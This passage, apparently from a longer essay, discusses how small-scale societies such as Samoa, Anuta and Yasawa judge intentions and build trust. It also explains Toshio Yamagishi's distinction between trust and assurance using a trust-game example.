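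People also watch one another. Traditional Samoan houses have no walls, and the usual greeting on the road is "Where are you going?" Duranti points out that people who answer are accounting for themselves, which commits them to having a proper reason for being there.

Exchange also gives people visible evidence of whom to trust. On Anuta, a Polynesian island in the Solomon Islands, people define their kin as those who show *aropa*, a word close to "love" or "compassion", mainly by sharing food, land and houses. People can therefore judge whether to count on a relative by what that relative has given. Richard Feinberg, who reported this, found that Anutans still often speculate about what others really intend, and that they use feelings and intentions to predict behaviour.

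Some communities have occasions for making private feelings public. Before a battle, men of a Ku Waru clan in Papua New Guinea gathered to confess grievances and wrongs, and the others usually forgave them. The men believed that anyone who hid a grievance was more likely to die in the fighting. Because of the custom, they did not have to guess which of their companions resented them.

McNamara and colleagues offer two explanations for why a society might discourage talk about minds. The first is that people's private thoughts add little to a prediction where strict rules settle most of what they do. The second is that people on a small island may be better off not making accusations they can't prove, because it is hard to move away from a quarrel. The first explanation is incomplete, since the Indo-Fijians also live in close communities with strong obligations but judged mainly by intentions.

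### Trust and assurance

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance. In his terms, you trust someone if you expect him to treat you well because of his character or his goodwill towards you, and you have assurance if you expect him to do so because it is in his interest. Yamagishi imagined a man with a device in his throat that would make him swallow a thousand needles whenever he told a lie. Anyone who knew about the device would believe him, even without thinking he was honest.

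Much of what holds a small village together looks like assurance. Suppose the receiver in the trust game lives in a village that would fine him 20 dollars for keeping all 30 dollars instead of returning half. Keeping it all gains him only 15 dollars, so he does better to return half even if he is entirely selfish. The sender can then hand over her money without asking what she would do in his place. She has to expect the village to impose the fine, but she can judge that from its past conduct, even if she knows nothing about how the receiver thinks.

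Assurance works only while the incentive lasts. Yamagishi used this to explain why, in surveys, Americans reported more trust in people in general than Japanese people did, although many outsiders thought of Japan as a high-trust society. On his account, the Japanese had relied on long-term relationships in which partners could watch and punish one another, so they had less reason to expect good treatment from strangers. A Samoan village differs from both countries, but the same limit would apply to a receiver who was about to leave the island for good or whose choice nobody would see.

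People in these societies do not rely on assurance alone. An Anutan who shares his land may do it out of affection, and his relatives may value it for that reason. But it is hard for others to tell whether he acts from affection or because he feels they expect it, and people who decline to consider his motives can't use the difference to predict what he will do when sharing becomes harder.

Judging by outcomes also discards information that would help predict behavior. Suppose one man accidentally spoils a village's water, and another tries to poison it but picks a harmless plant by mistake. If the village demands compensation only for damage, only the first man pays, though the second is more likely to do harm next time. The Yasawans' ratings suggest that they would judge the failed poisoning to be wrong, but less wrong than the accident.

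Roles and rules are least useful in situations they don't cover. Mayer notes that when rules of conduct are unclear or conflict, a Samoan who wants to know how others will judge her can only guess what they will think. She might also ask them, or wait for them to speak. The Korowai often learn what others are thinking by talking to them, and take great care to announce their own intentions so that nobody misreads them. But sometimes a person has to act before anyone has spoken. If the weaver had come to the woman's house for something she had never asked for before, knowing that she wove mats would not have helped the woman.
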